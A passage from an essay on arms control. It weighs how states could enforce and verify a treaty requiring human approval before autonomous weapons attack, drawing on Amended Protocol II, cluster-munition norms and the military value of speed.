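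A state's own institutions can also help enforce its promises. Amended Protocol II requires states to train their forces in its rules and to punish people who wilfully kill civilians in breach of them. A treaty on human approval could likewise require states to criminalize removing the approval step, since the engineers who change the software setting can see it even though a rival state can't. Gubrud and Altmann would also oblige soldiers to report violations.

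Allies can apply pressure too, but don't always. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026), after Biden approved cluster munitions for Ukraine in 2023, some travelled through Germany, which had signed the treaty banning them. A norm may also influence states that never accepted it. The US has not used cluster munitions since a single strike in Yemen in 2009, and Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) warns that buying new ones weakens the stigma attached to them. That stigma may partly explain why the US has not used them since, but so may a lack of military need.

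Critics reply that only scrupulous states will keep promises that no one can verify. In some countries, courts, legislators and journalists can penalize or expose a government that breaks its promise, but a government that faces none of them can sign the same text and ignore it. Altmann warns that honest states can end up cheating because they fear that a partner will. States can also give up dumdum bullets, which seldom decide a battle, more easily than speed, which he considers probably the strongest military motive for letting machines attack by themselves.

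How much this matters depends on what a state would gain by cheating. Reviewing 50 nominations a week at ten minutes each takes a little over eight hours, so an army in the town would gain very little by secretly skipping the review. But when two drone swarms fight each other, a few seconds may decide which survives. A state would find it much harder to keep waiting for its officers if it suspected that the enemy no longer waited for its own.

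In their reply, the critics also assume that a state makes the promise only in exchange for the same promise from its rival. But a government that thinks it owes truck drivers a human decision would still owe them one whatever the enemy does, and a government that keeps officers in the decision because they catch mistakes benefits even if its rival cheats. A government that would give up speed only if its rival did the same has more reason to bargain for limits it can check.
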